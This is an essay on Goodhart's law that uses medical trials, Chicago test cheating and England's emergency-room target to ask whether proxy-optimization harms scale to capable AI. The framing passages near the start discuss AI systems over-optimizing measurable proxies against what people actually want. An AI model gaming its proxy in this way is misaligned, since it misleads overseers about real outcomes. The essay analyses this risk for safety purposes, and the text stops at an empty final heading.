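# Whether the harms of human-run targets predict the harms of more capable AI optimizers

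## The question and the terms it needs

People who cannot measure what they want often pursue something they can measure instead. A school system pursues test scores because learning is hard to observe, and a hospital pursues short waits because good care is hard to count. Sometimes this harms things the number doesn't measure, and in some cases the harm has grown as people pushed harder on the number. Modern AI systems pursue numbers too, since training adjusts a system until its score on some measure improves. One might therefore infer that because harm grew with pressure when people pursued a target, it will also grow, perhaps faster, when a more capable AI system pursues one.

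Thomas and Uminsky (2020) draw this inference directly in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. They reviewed cases in which metrics had gone wrong, including one at the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) as a measure of long-term customer relationships. The bank put intense pressure on staff to raise it, and employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Thomas and Uminsky argue that deep learning makes a measure the target by definition and that AI can be unusually efficient at optimizing metrics, so they expect AI to heighten the same risks. However, most of the cases they chose are ones where a metric failed, so the review doesn't show how often metrics fail or whether the damage grows with the pressure to improve them.

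In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure". The essay *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates this as the claim that easy-to-measure goals are easier for anybody to optimize than hard-to-measure ones, but that the gap is much larger for machine learning models than for humans and their institutions. AI would then optimize the easy targets well past the point where they correlate with what people want. The critic doubts that this is likely enough to worry about, but calls none of the objections decisive.

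### Goal, proxy and omitted variable

Software that grades school essays, which at least 22 American states used when Thomas and Uminsky wrote, illustrates the terms "goal", "proxy" and "omitted variable". The goal is what the people who set a target want, whether or not anyone can measure it, and in this case they want good writing. The proxy is the measurable quantity they pursue in its place. The software's score is a proxy based mainly on things like sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. An omitted variable is something that matters to the goal but is missing from the proxy, such as whether the essay makes sense. Because the software doesn't check for this, computer-generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words scores well.

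John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give several reasons why it is rarely possible to reward a goal directly instead of using a proxy. Many goals are too abstract to observe. A perfect proxy for a complex goal would have to account for every consequence of every action anyone might take, including actions nobody has thought of yet. And whoever hands out the rewards has to rank the options consistently, which tends to reduce everything to a single scale. So even a carefully designed proxy will usually omit some variables.

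### Three ways to optimize more

Suppose a state wants higher scores from the essay grader. It can raise the stakes, for instance by using the score to decide who graduates. Students can rely more heavily on a method they already know, writing longer essays with rarer words. Or somebody can look for new methods and discover the gibberish generator.

People use "more optimization" to describe several different changes. Optimization pressure, or dose, is how hard an agent pursues the proxy. The term is only useful if one specifies whether the stakes, the strength of a treatment or the agent's capability increased. Search breadth is how many different strategies an optimizer can find and compare. It can vary independently of pressure, since an optimizer can push very hard on one strategy or try a thousand gently.

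In practice the two tend to rise together, as they did in Hanoi, the opening example in John and colleagues' paper. In 1902 French colonial officials there, afraid of bubonic plague, offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails instead, and at the same time opened the scheme to the general population at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in. Then people noticed living rats without tails in the city, and some residents turned out to be breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Because the officials had changed the proxy and the number of people looking for ways to satisfy it at the same time, it's hard to tell from the outcome how much damage each change did.

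Most of the human record comes from cases where the stakes or the push varied. A medical trial gives one group of patients more treatment than another, and a government ties jobs or budgets to a score. People may search harder when more depends on the result, but their ability stays about the same. A more capable AI model can push harder on known levers and also find levers that its predecessors missed. If newly found levers cause most of the harm, evidence about stakes and push may not predict the effects of greater capability well. This is the main reason to doubt the inference from human-run targets to AI. The harm from AI could be worse than the human record suggests, but a broader search could also find strategies that serve the goal better.

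### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. It comes from monetary policy in the early 1970s, when several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

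The law covers several different processes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cannot see the goal and so admits only those states of the world where the proxy exceeds some cut-off. Raising the cut-off is one way of adding pressure. They distinguish four mechanisms by which the proxy and the goal then come apart:

- Regressional: picking the highest proxy scores also picks the largest errors in the proxy. A basketball team that drafts on height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggested.
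- Extremal: pressure moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned low down fails high up.
- Causal: acting on the system changes the relationship itself. Someone who uses wind measurements to site windmills, and then builds a great many of them, alters the wind.
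- Adversarial: other agents with aims of their own exploit the proxy. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill.

Some of these are much more worrying than others. Regressional error is unavoidable with an inexact proxy, but in the simple model, where the error is ordinary random noise, a higher proxy score still means a better result on average, though the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant note that with causal effects, an extreme intervention can do worse than a moderate one.

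In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) expect the mechanisms to appear in roughly this order as optimization power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Under weak optimization, the extremal kind may not be visible at all. They also argue that the adversarial kind needs no outside enemy, because a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain options that implement adversarial strategies. If they are right, fixing the failures visible at today's level of capability is weak evidence about the next level. However, they base the ordering on how the mechanisms work and offer no measurements for it.

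### When pressure leads to failure

John and colleagues set two conditions for what they call a pressure towards proxy failure. First, feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for those who produce it. They add that many writers tie the size of the pressure to the stakes. Second, the system must be complex enough that several causal paths lead to the proxy, some of which at least partly bypass the goal.

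The second condition explains which way behaviour drifts. Some actions, like killing a wild rat, raise both the proxy and the goal. Others, like cutting off a rat's tail and letting it go, raise only the proxy. Still others, like blocking up a sewer, serve the goal without raising the proxy. Whoever sets the target wants more of the first kind, but actions that raise only the proxy earn the same reward and often seem to be easier. Effort therefore shifts towards them, sometimes away from useful work that the proxy misses. Breeding rats was worse still, since it raised the proxy and damaged the goal.

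Both conditions can be met without anyone cheating on purpose. Blind selection, as in evolution or neural network training, is enough, because a process that keeps sampling options and retaining the high scorers will eventually retain some that score high for the wrong reason. John and colleagues also hypothesize that the more complex a system's causes are, the less likely the best action for the proxy is to be the best for the goal, though they say this still needs rigorous testing.

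John and colleagues say explicitly that pressure does not guarantee failure. A proxy can have such a direct causal link to its goal that nobody can fake it, and some biologists believe certain animal signals work this way. A proxy can also inflate, as school grades have, and still carry information about who is better than whom. And if the regulator is under pressure to get results, it has a reason to notice when the proxy drifts from the goal and to change the measure. They cite the history of medicines. Drug companies kept finding loopholes during the twentieth century and regulators kept closing them, and drugs became much safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

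If pressure rose in a human case and little harm followed, the two conditions may not both have held, or they may have held while some constraint prevented the harm. In the second case, the result carries over to AI only if the same constraint also limits an AI system.

### Direction, slope and threshold

A dose-response relation describes how harm changes as optimization pressure rises. Someone who applies such a relation from people to AI could be making any of three claims. The weakest is about direction, that more pressure will bring more harm with AI because it did with people. A stronger claim is about slope, or how much harm each further step of pressure adds. That requires a common scale, and nobody has a unit that covers a cent per rat tail, a dose of medicine and the capability of a language model. The third claim is about a threshold, a level of pressure at which harm begins or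 suddenly worsens. Such a level may exist but be far from where the claim places it.

Even the direction in which stronger optimization of a proxy moves the goal isn't guaranteed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. They prove that the effect of selecting for ever higher proxy values depends critically on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Over-optimizing can be useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form.

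*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to cases where the goal and the error depend on each other. In its first example both follow a bell curve. The goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and the covariance between them is *c*. If *a* is larger than *b*, the options whose proxy score exceeds a high cut-off *m* have an average goal value close to *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, that is four fifths of the cut-off, so moving the cut-off from 10 to 20 raises the average goal value from about 8 to about 16. The same move roughly halves the correlation between proxy and goal among the options above the cut-off. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "benign" for this outcome, in which the goal keeps improving while the proxy becomes less and less informative.

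In the second example, extreme errors are much more common, and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal. As the cut-off *m* rises, the average goal value falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/*m* raised to the power *s* − 1, where *s* is larger when the error's tail is thinner. With *s* = 3, doubling the cut-off cuts the goal to a quarter. A thinner tail makes the decline faster in this example, whereas earlier work that assumed goal and error were independent found that a thicker tail made things worse. So one needs to know how the goal and the error are related as well as how large the errors get, and people running a real target generally know neither.

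A simple limit on which options exist can create a threshold. Suppose a proxy and a goal each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and no option lies more than 5 units from the centre on a plot of the two. An optimizer draws options at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score. Over roughly the first ten thousand draws, the expected goal value climbs to about 2.7. After that, the highest proxy scores lie at the edge, where an option can score higher on the proxy only by scoring lower on the goal. The expected goal value then falls, returning to 0 in the limit. An organisation that could compare only a few thousand options would see steady improvement and could reasonably conclude that the proxy was safe to maximize, which would be true at its scale but not for a system that can compare many billions.

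A designer who cannot locate such a threshold might instead keep an AI system within a verified bound. This is a limit that a checking component has shown the system to respect, provided that its mathematical description of the world and its statement of which effects are acceptable are both correct. The guarantee does not cover any variable that either one omits.

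## Blood sugar and anaemia targets: harm when only the dose was raised

Medical trials give the cleanest evidence on what happens when people push harder on a proxy, because researchers randomly assign patients to more or less intensive treatment. The groups therefore start alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference in deaths comes from either the treatment or chance. In the trials below, dose means the strength of a treatment. The doctors used known drugs and didn't look for new ways to reach the target.

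### ACCORD: more deaths at the lower target

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood. Doctors track it with glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a percentage that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. HbA1c looked like a good proxy for health. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) cites observational studies in which each extra percentage point was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, and a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. Guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for some patients, although no large enough trial had tested whether lowering HbA1c prevents heart attacks and strokes.

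The ACCORD trial checked this in 10,251 patients at 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62, their median HbA1c was 8.1%, and all of them had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Doctors aimed for a normal HbA1c, below 6.0%, in the intensive group and for 7.0 to 7.9% in the standard group. Within a year the medians had settled at 6.4% and 7.5%, so intensive treatment lowered the proxy substantially but did not reach its target.

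After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, against 203 in the standard group, or about one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). On the recommendation of an independent safety committee, researchers moved the intensive group to standard treatment in February 2008, 17 months before the trial's planned end.

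Under intensive treatment, nonfatal heart attacks fell by about a quarter, but deaths from cardiovascular causes rose by about a third. The main outcome combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It occurred in slightly fewer patients under intensive treatment (352 against 371), a difference that chance could easily produce, so the combined figure alone did not show the rise in cardiovascular deaths.

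The increase in deaths is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The confidence interval almost includes 1, and death from any cause was a secondary outcome. Gerstein and colleagues ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups, and calculate a 54% chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone if the tests were independent. However, the safety committee was responsible for monitoring total mortality from the start.

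Later follow-up weakened the finding. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports no clear difference in total deaths over a median of 8.8 years from the start of treatment. Cardiovascular deaths were still more common among patients who had been in the intensive group, but the hazard ratio had fallen from 1.49 during the treatment phase to 1.20.

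### ADVANCE: nearly the same blood sugar, no extra deaths

*Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, 2008) reported a trial of similar size that lowered HbA1c to nearly the same level and found no increase in deaths. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the intensive group.

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 10,251 in two countries | 11,140 in 20 countries |
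| HbA1c at the start | 8.1% (median) | 7.5% (mean) |
| Intensive target | below 6.0% | 6.5% or less |
| HbA1c reached | 6.4% v 7.5% | 6.5% v 7.3% |
| Speed in the intensive group | 6.7% within four months | 6.5% after two to three years |
| Drugs in the intensive group | any on the market, with more use of every class | gliclazide first, others added in steps |
| Weight | gain of 3.5 kg v 0.4 kg at three years | 0.7 kg higher on average |
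| Deaths | 5.0% v 4.0% | 8.9% v 9.6% |
| Hazard ratio for death | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) |

ADVANCE also found a benefit: 4.1% of the intensive group developed new or worsening kidney disease, against 5.2% of the standard group.

If dose means the HbA1c that patients reached, ADVANCE and ACCORD gave almost the same dose but got different results. Chance could explain some of the difference, since the two confidence intervals overlap between 1.01 and 1.06. But the trials also lowered HbA1c in very different ways. ADVANCE patients began with gliclazide, a pill that lowers blood sugar, and their doctors added metformin, other pills and finally insulin as needed. Heller (2009), in *A Summary of the ADVANCE Trial*, suggests that the slow fall in HbA1c may have limited side effects. In ACCORD, the intensive group's HbA1c fell by about 1.4 points in the first four months.

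Neither trial randomized how fast HbA1c fell or which drugs were used, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. The patients also differed. For example, ADVANCE excluded people who already definitely needed long-term insulin. Starting HbA1c is a weaker explanation for the difference in results than it first appears, because Patel and colleagues found no sign of harm to the heart and blood vessels among patients who started at about the same level as those in ACCORD.

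A third trial, VADT, doesn't settle the matter. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, its 1,791 patients started at a median HbA1c of 9.5% and ended at 6.9% under intensive treatment and 8.4% under standard treatment. The gap between the two groups was wider than in ACCORD or ADVANCE, yet deaths were only 6.5% higher under intensive treatment, a difference well within the range of chance.

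### Why nobody could identify the cause

ACCORD tested a lower blood sugar target together with other changes in treatment. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs in more combinations, their blood sugar fell faster, and their medication changed about twice as often. They also saw their doctors more often. Any of the drug-related differences could have caused deaths, alone or together, and no group in the trial received one component without the others.

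Comparing patients within the intensive group doesn't solve this, because doctors adjusted each patient's treatment based on how they responded. If patients on a certain drug died more often, the drug might have killed them, or doctors might have given it to patients who were already doing badly. Gerstein and colleagues looked at individual drugs, weight change and episodes of very low blood sugar, and found no explanation.

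Very low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, was the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths. Each year 3.1% of the intensive group had an episode that needed medical help, against 1.0% of the standard group. *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Bonds, Miller and colleagues, 2010) counted as severe every episode in which the patient needed help from anyone, and estimated that these episodes could account for 15 deaths in the intensive group and 10 in the standard group. The difference of five is less than a tenth of the 57 extra deaths in the paper's data. Among patients who had needed medical help for an episode, those in the intensive group were less likely to die than those in the standard group.

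This makes recorded severe episodes a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out unnoticed episodes, since the trial did not routinely monitor blood sugar continuously. The question remains open. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a 2026 review, still says the harm in ACCORD is considered to be related to hypoglycaemia.

### Pressure applied and level reached

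Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that within the intensive group, each extra percentage point of average HbA1c during treatment went with a 66% higher risk of death. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low blood sugar levels were themselves dangerous, because the extra deaths should then have occurred mostly among the patients whose HbA1c fell furthest. In the standard group, the corresponding figure was 14%, which was compatible with no effect. Intensive treatment appeared riskier than standard treatment only for patients whose average stayed above 7%. At about 40% of visits in the intensive group, the patient's average was 7% or higher.

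Suppose one patient in the intensive group gets down to 6.3% on two drugs, while another stays at 7.8% on four drugs, including insulin, and the doctor keeps adding more. Both have the same dose if dose means the target that the trial assigned. The first has the higher dose if it means the level reached, and the second does if it means the amount of medicine. An analysis therefore has to separate the pressure applied from the level reached, because harm may increase with one but not the other.

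The trial randomized only the target, so it can't show that the deaths came from intensifying treatment in patients whose blood sugar wouldn't come down. Those patients may have been sicker to begin with, or may have taken their medicines irregularly. Riddle and colleagues also warn that they planned the analysis after treatment had begun and that many events during treatment could have influenced the results. A later reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and, as its title indicates, finds the opposite of the original trial. Unlike that trial, it estimates roughly what the treatment would have done if patients had kept to it, and the estimate depends on a statistical model of the switching. None of these analyses overturns the randomized comparison, in which assigning patients to the intensive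 strategy led to more deaths.

Riddle and colleagues' result fits the causal mechanism of Goodhart's law better than the extremal one. The relationship between HbA1c and health seems to have held among patients as they were, then changed when doctors used drugs to force the number down. An extremal failure would mean that the usual relationship breaks down at very low HbA1c levels themselves.

### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

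The anaemia trials have a similar structure. Damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells. Doctors can replace it with drugs such as epoetin and darbepoetin. To track the effect, they measure haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, or haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. Because patients with severe anaemia do badly, a normal reading seemed a sensible target.

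*The effects of normal as compared with low hematocrit values* (Besarab, Bolton and colleagues, 1998) reported the Normal Hematocrit trial, which enrolled 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. Doctors aimed for a normal haematocrit of about 42% in one group and about 30% in the other. Mortality after one and two years was 7% higher in the normal group, according to Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease*, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Yet within both groups, patients with higher haematocrits had lower mortality. As in ACCORD, higher mortality went with pushing harder towards the target, not with getting closer to it.

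*The Korean Clinical Research Center for End-Stage Renal Disease Study* found a similar pattern in observational data on 1,276 dialysis patients. Those on a high dose whose haemoglobin stayed below 10 grams per decilitre had 2.25 times the risk of death of those on a lower dose with a haemoglobin of 10 to 11. Doctors give more of the drug to patients who respond poorly, so this comparison can't establish that the drug caused the deaths.

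CHOIR (2006) compared haemoglobin targets of 13.5 and 11.3 grams per decilitre in 1,432 patients who were not yet on dialysis. The main outcome combined death, heart attack and hospitalization for heart failure or stroke. The higher-target group had 125 such events and the lower-target group had 97. *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* gives the hazard ratio as 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74). One weakness is that the investigators changed the targets after enrolling about a quarter of the patients, as *Epoetin Alfa and Risk for Complications* records. A more serious one is that the higher-target group had more severe heart failure at the outset, along with more past hypertension and bypass surgery, according to *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression*.

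TREAT (2009) was larger, with 4,038 patients who had diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. One group received darbepoetin to bring their haemoglobin to about 13 grams per decilitre. The other received a placebo, and darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. There was no clear overall harm, with a hazard ratio for death or a cardiovascular event of 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17), but the hazard ratio for stroke was 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68). Whether harm grew with dose in TREAT therefore depends on which harm is counted, and on whether a trial that mostly compared a drug with no drug can be said to compare doses. *Hemoglobin Targets for Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Anemia*, a meta-analysis, found a relative risk of stroke of 1.27 (0.73 to 2.23) in the three trials where both groups received drugs of this kind.

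Reviews that pool the trials don't fully agree, but the evidence that higher targets increase cardiovascular events is stronger than the evidence that they increase deaths. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) combines the Normal Hematocrit trial with eight later ones and reports more deaths and more events involving clots and blood vessels at higher targets. The British *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* cites pooled results with 24% more cardiovascular events at higher targets among patients not on dialysis, but no difference in deaths. For dialysis patients, it cites no significant difference in either.

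In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless dropped its target range for haemoglobin and recommended the lowest dose that would reduce the need for transfusions, according to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia*. Doctors following this advice would limit the dose instead of aiming for a particular haemoglobin level.

### Harm without gaming, and the missing curve

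This harm didn't require anyone to game the number. In ACCORD, a central laboratory measured HbA1c without knowing which group a patient was in, and the readings really fell. The trial report mentions no link between the readings and anyone's pay or career, so staff had little reason to look for the shortcuts that people under a school or hospital target may seek. John and colleagues' first condition for a pressure towards proxy failure is that feedback based on the proxy has consequences for those who produce it, and this was mostly absent. Their second condition was present, because drugs can lower HbA1c in ways that do little for the heart. Doctors in the intensive group tried more combinations of drugs, but they chose from those already on the market. An AI system that pursued a proxy by ordinary, well-understood means could cause harm in the same way, though we can't tell from the trials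 how much harm a broader search would add.

These trials also provide little evidence about the shape of the dose-response relation. ACCORD compared only two targets, so its result is consistent with harm that rises steadily, harm that begins only past a threshold, or harm that falls before it rises. ADVANCE can't serve as a third point on the same curve because its patients, drugs and pace were all different.

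*Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (2026) gets closer by comparing three haemoglobin ranges under one dosing protocol. It used the records of 8,628 British dialysis patients to imitate a trial. The method copies each patient's record into every strategy, drops a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that strategy, and gives the remaining copies extra weight to compensate. Compared with a target of 9.5 to 11.5 grams per decilitre, the hazard ratio for death over eight months was 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) for 10.5 to 12.5, and 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) for 12.5 to 14.5. The risk of death may fall and then rise as the target increases, but the intervals are wide enough that it may not change at all.

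## School tests and emergency-room waits: how staff responded to higher stakes

The doctors in the diabetes and anaemia trials had little to gain personally from a good reading, but teachers and hospital managers often have a lot to gain from a good number and can look for unplanned ways to improve it. In the two cases below, "dose" means the stakes, or what people stand to lose when the number is bad. Chicago's schools raised the stakes on a test in 1996, and England's emergency departments came under a waiting-time target in 2004. Staff found shortcuts in both places, and some of the improvement in Chicago was an illusion, but the target in England seems to have saved lives.

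### Detecting cheating from answer sheets

Every May, Chicago's public elementary schools gave pupils the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and maths. Until 1996, teachers and parents used the scores mainly to see how a child was doing. Then a new head of the school system, Paul Vallas, attached consequences to them. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If the school didn't improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The district also began holding back third, sixth and eighth graders who scored below a minimum in reading or maths.

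After the test, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) combined two indicators to look for signs of such changes in pupils' answers to each question from 1993 to 2000.

The first sign of cheating is a jump in scores that doesn't last. If a teacher changes pupils' answers, the class does very well that year and badly the next, because the pupils never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes on a scale from 0 to 1, then calculated *g*² + (1 − *h*)², where *g* is the rank this year and *h* is the same pupils' rank the following year. A class in the middle both years gets 0.5, and a class that falls from the 95th percentile to the 5th gets about 1.8. A class at the 95th percentile in both years gets only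 0.9, so the formula mostly avoids flagging good teachers whose pupils keep improving.

The second indicator is a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether answers were unusually similar across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

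An honest class can have suspicious answers or a large temporary jump in scores. In most classes the two indicators were only weakly related, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with a large temporary jump rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the range to the suspicious end and counted the excess above it as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4 to 5.6% of classes each year.

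This is probably an underestimate. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by changing three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, their method detected it only 4% of the time. Even with six answers changed for half the class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases. However, it wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher who raised scores by six questions for half the class only 2% of the time.

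*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) also describes an experiment that provides the best evidence that the method works. In spring 2002 the district retested over 100 classes a few weeks after the normal test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units. The citywide average gain on the normal reading test was 14.3.

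| Classes retested | Gain on the normal test | Gain on the retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious answers and large gains (reading) | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains (reading) | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers (reading) | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The extra gain disappeared in the classes that Jacob and Levitt most suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept theirs. The second row shows one way cheating could harm pupils, since the false scores hid that they had made only about half the normal progress.

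### How cheating changed when the stakes rose

Averaged over all classes, the increase in cheating after the reforms was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was clear in weak classes. In a class one standard deviation below average, each of the two policies raised the probability of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, a large increase given that the average rate by the same strict definition was 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. They were unlikely to be in schools at risk of probation, and few of their pupils were at risk of repeating a year.

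Comparing strong and weak classes makes it less likely that something else happening in Chicago at the time caused the increase. Teachers also tended to cheat for pupils just below the national norm, where a few more correct answers would do most to keep a school off probation.

The stakes for teachers were not especially high. The district did not reconstitute any elementary school on probation during the period, and holding pupils back had no direct effect on teachers' pay. A fairly mild threat was therefore enough to increase cheating. The study compares cheating before and after the policies, not across a series of rising penalties, so it can't show how steeply cheating rises with the stakes or whether it starts at some threshold. If higher stakes also made cheats more careful, the method would have missed some of the increase.

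But cheating accounted for no more than a tenth of the rise in Chicago's scores, according to a Chicago Reporter article on an early version of the research that put the share of cheating classrooms at about 2%.

Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply after the reforms, compared with both the district's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. However, younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state test. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from greater effort by pupils. Teachers also placed more children in special education, pre-emptively held some back a year, and shifted away from science and social studies.

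The gap between the two tests means that the rise in the high-stakes score overstated how much these pupils had learned in general, even where nobody altered an answer sheet. The pupils may still have learned something, since the tests may cover different material and children may not try hard when a result doesn't count. It is harder to determine whether the reforms left Chicago's children better or worse off overall, because no single measure covers reading, science and the effects of repeating a year.

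### England's four-hour target

From 2004, the English target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. The goal was better emergency care, and the proxy was the share of patients who left the department in time.

Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95% in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, while its average revenue per patient was about $140. Many departments installed systems that flagged patients as the deadline approached, and employed people to track waiting times.

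Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a very large spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. Data from a major American hospital showed no such spike.

Gruber and colleagues had no systematic waiting-time data from before the target and, because every hospital was subject to it, no untreated group to compare with. They fitted a smooth curve to departures before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in between without the target. By this estimate, patients in the affected range left 21 minutes earlier on average. Those who left before the deadline only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier.

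Patients who stay longest are often sicker, so moving some of them to before the four-hour deadline would change the death rate among patients who leave by then, even if the target had no effect on anyone's health. To estimate the effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the patients whom staff moved forward were similar to those who still stayed beyond four hours. After the correction, deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a 14% reduction. After a year, the reduction was about 3%.

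Staff also distorted treatment to meet the deadline. Patients became 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, more likely to be admitted to a ward, but the number of procedures and the length of stay did not increase significantly. Gruber and colleagues conclude that hospitals moved many of the extra patients to a ward just to end their recorded wait, and did little for them there.

I find the 14% figure less certain than the shorter waits.

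The estimate of deaths depends on an assumption about which patients staff moved forward. That assumption held up when Gruber and colleagues checked age and arrival by ambulance, but the patients moved forward had somewhat worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The target would look more beneficial than it was if staff neglected patients outside the affected range to meet the deadline for others. Gruber and colleagues found no sign of this among patients who would normally leave within three hours, but new arrivals likely to stay three to four hours waited longer when many other patients were close to the deadline.

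The study also covers only part of the policy. It estimates the effect of removing the incentive at four hours while keeping staffing and computer systems the same, so it can't show how care in 2012 compared with care before the target.

### The search for side effects

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Kelman and Friedman studied the target's early years. They distinguish gaming, which makes measured performance look better than it is, from effort substitution, which means neglecting what the target doesn't measure. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found that waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

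The two studies cover different years, and Gruber and colleagues had minute-by-minute data on individual patients, which may explain why their finding seems to conflict with the placeholder admissions. It also matters what counts as gaming. If a patient goes to a ward at three hours and 55 minutes, the recorded time is accurate because the patient has left the emergency department, but whether the hospital performed better depends on what happens to the patient next. Edwards and Black (2023) point out that patients moved to a holding unit to meet the target could wait longer for treatment.

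Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, are more critical of the English system as a whole. They describe it as a combination of targets and "terror", and argue that it assumed part of performance could stand for the whole and that gaming didn't matter. They describe ambulances queuing outside hospitals, which delayed the start of the four-hour clock until staff were confident of seeing the patients in time. In the worst case they recount, an eye department met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. These cases show that gaming happened and could do serious harm, but not how common it was.

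Another of their articles, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, points out that outsiders who rely on official figures can't tell whether a hospital that reports meeting a target improved or gamed the measure. This is a good reason to give more weight to death counts, which come from separate national records and are much harder to fake.

### What could explain the difference

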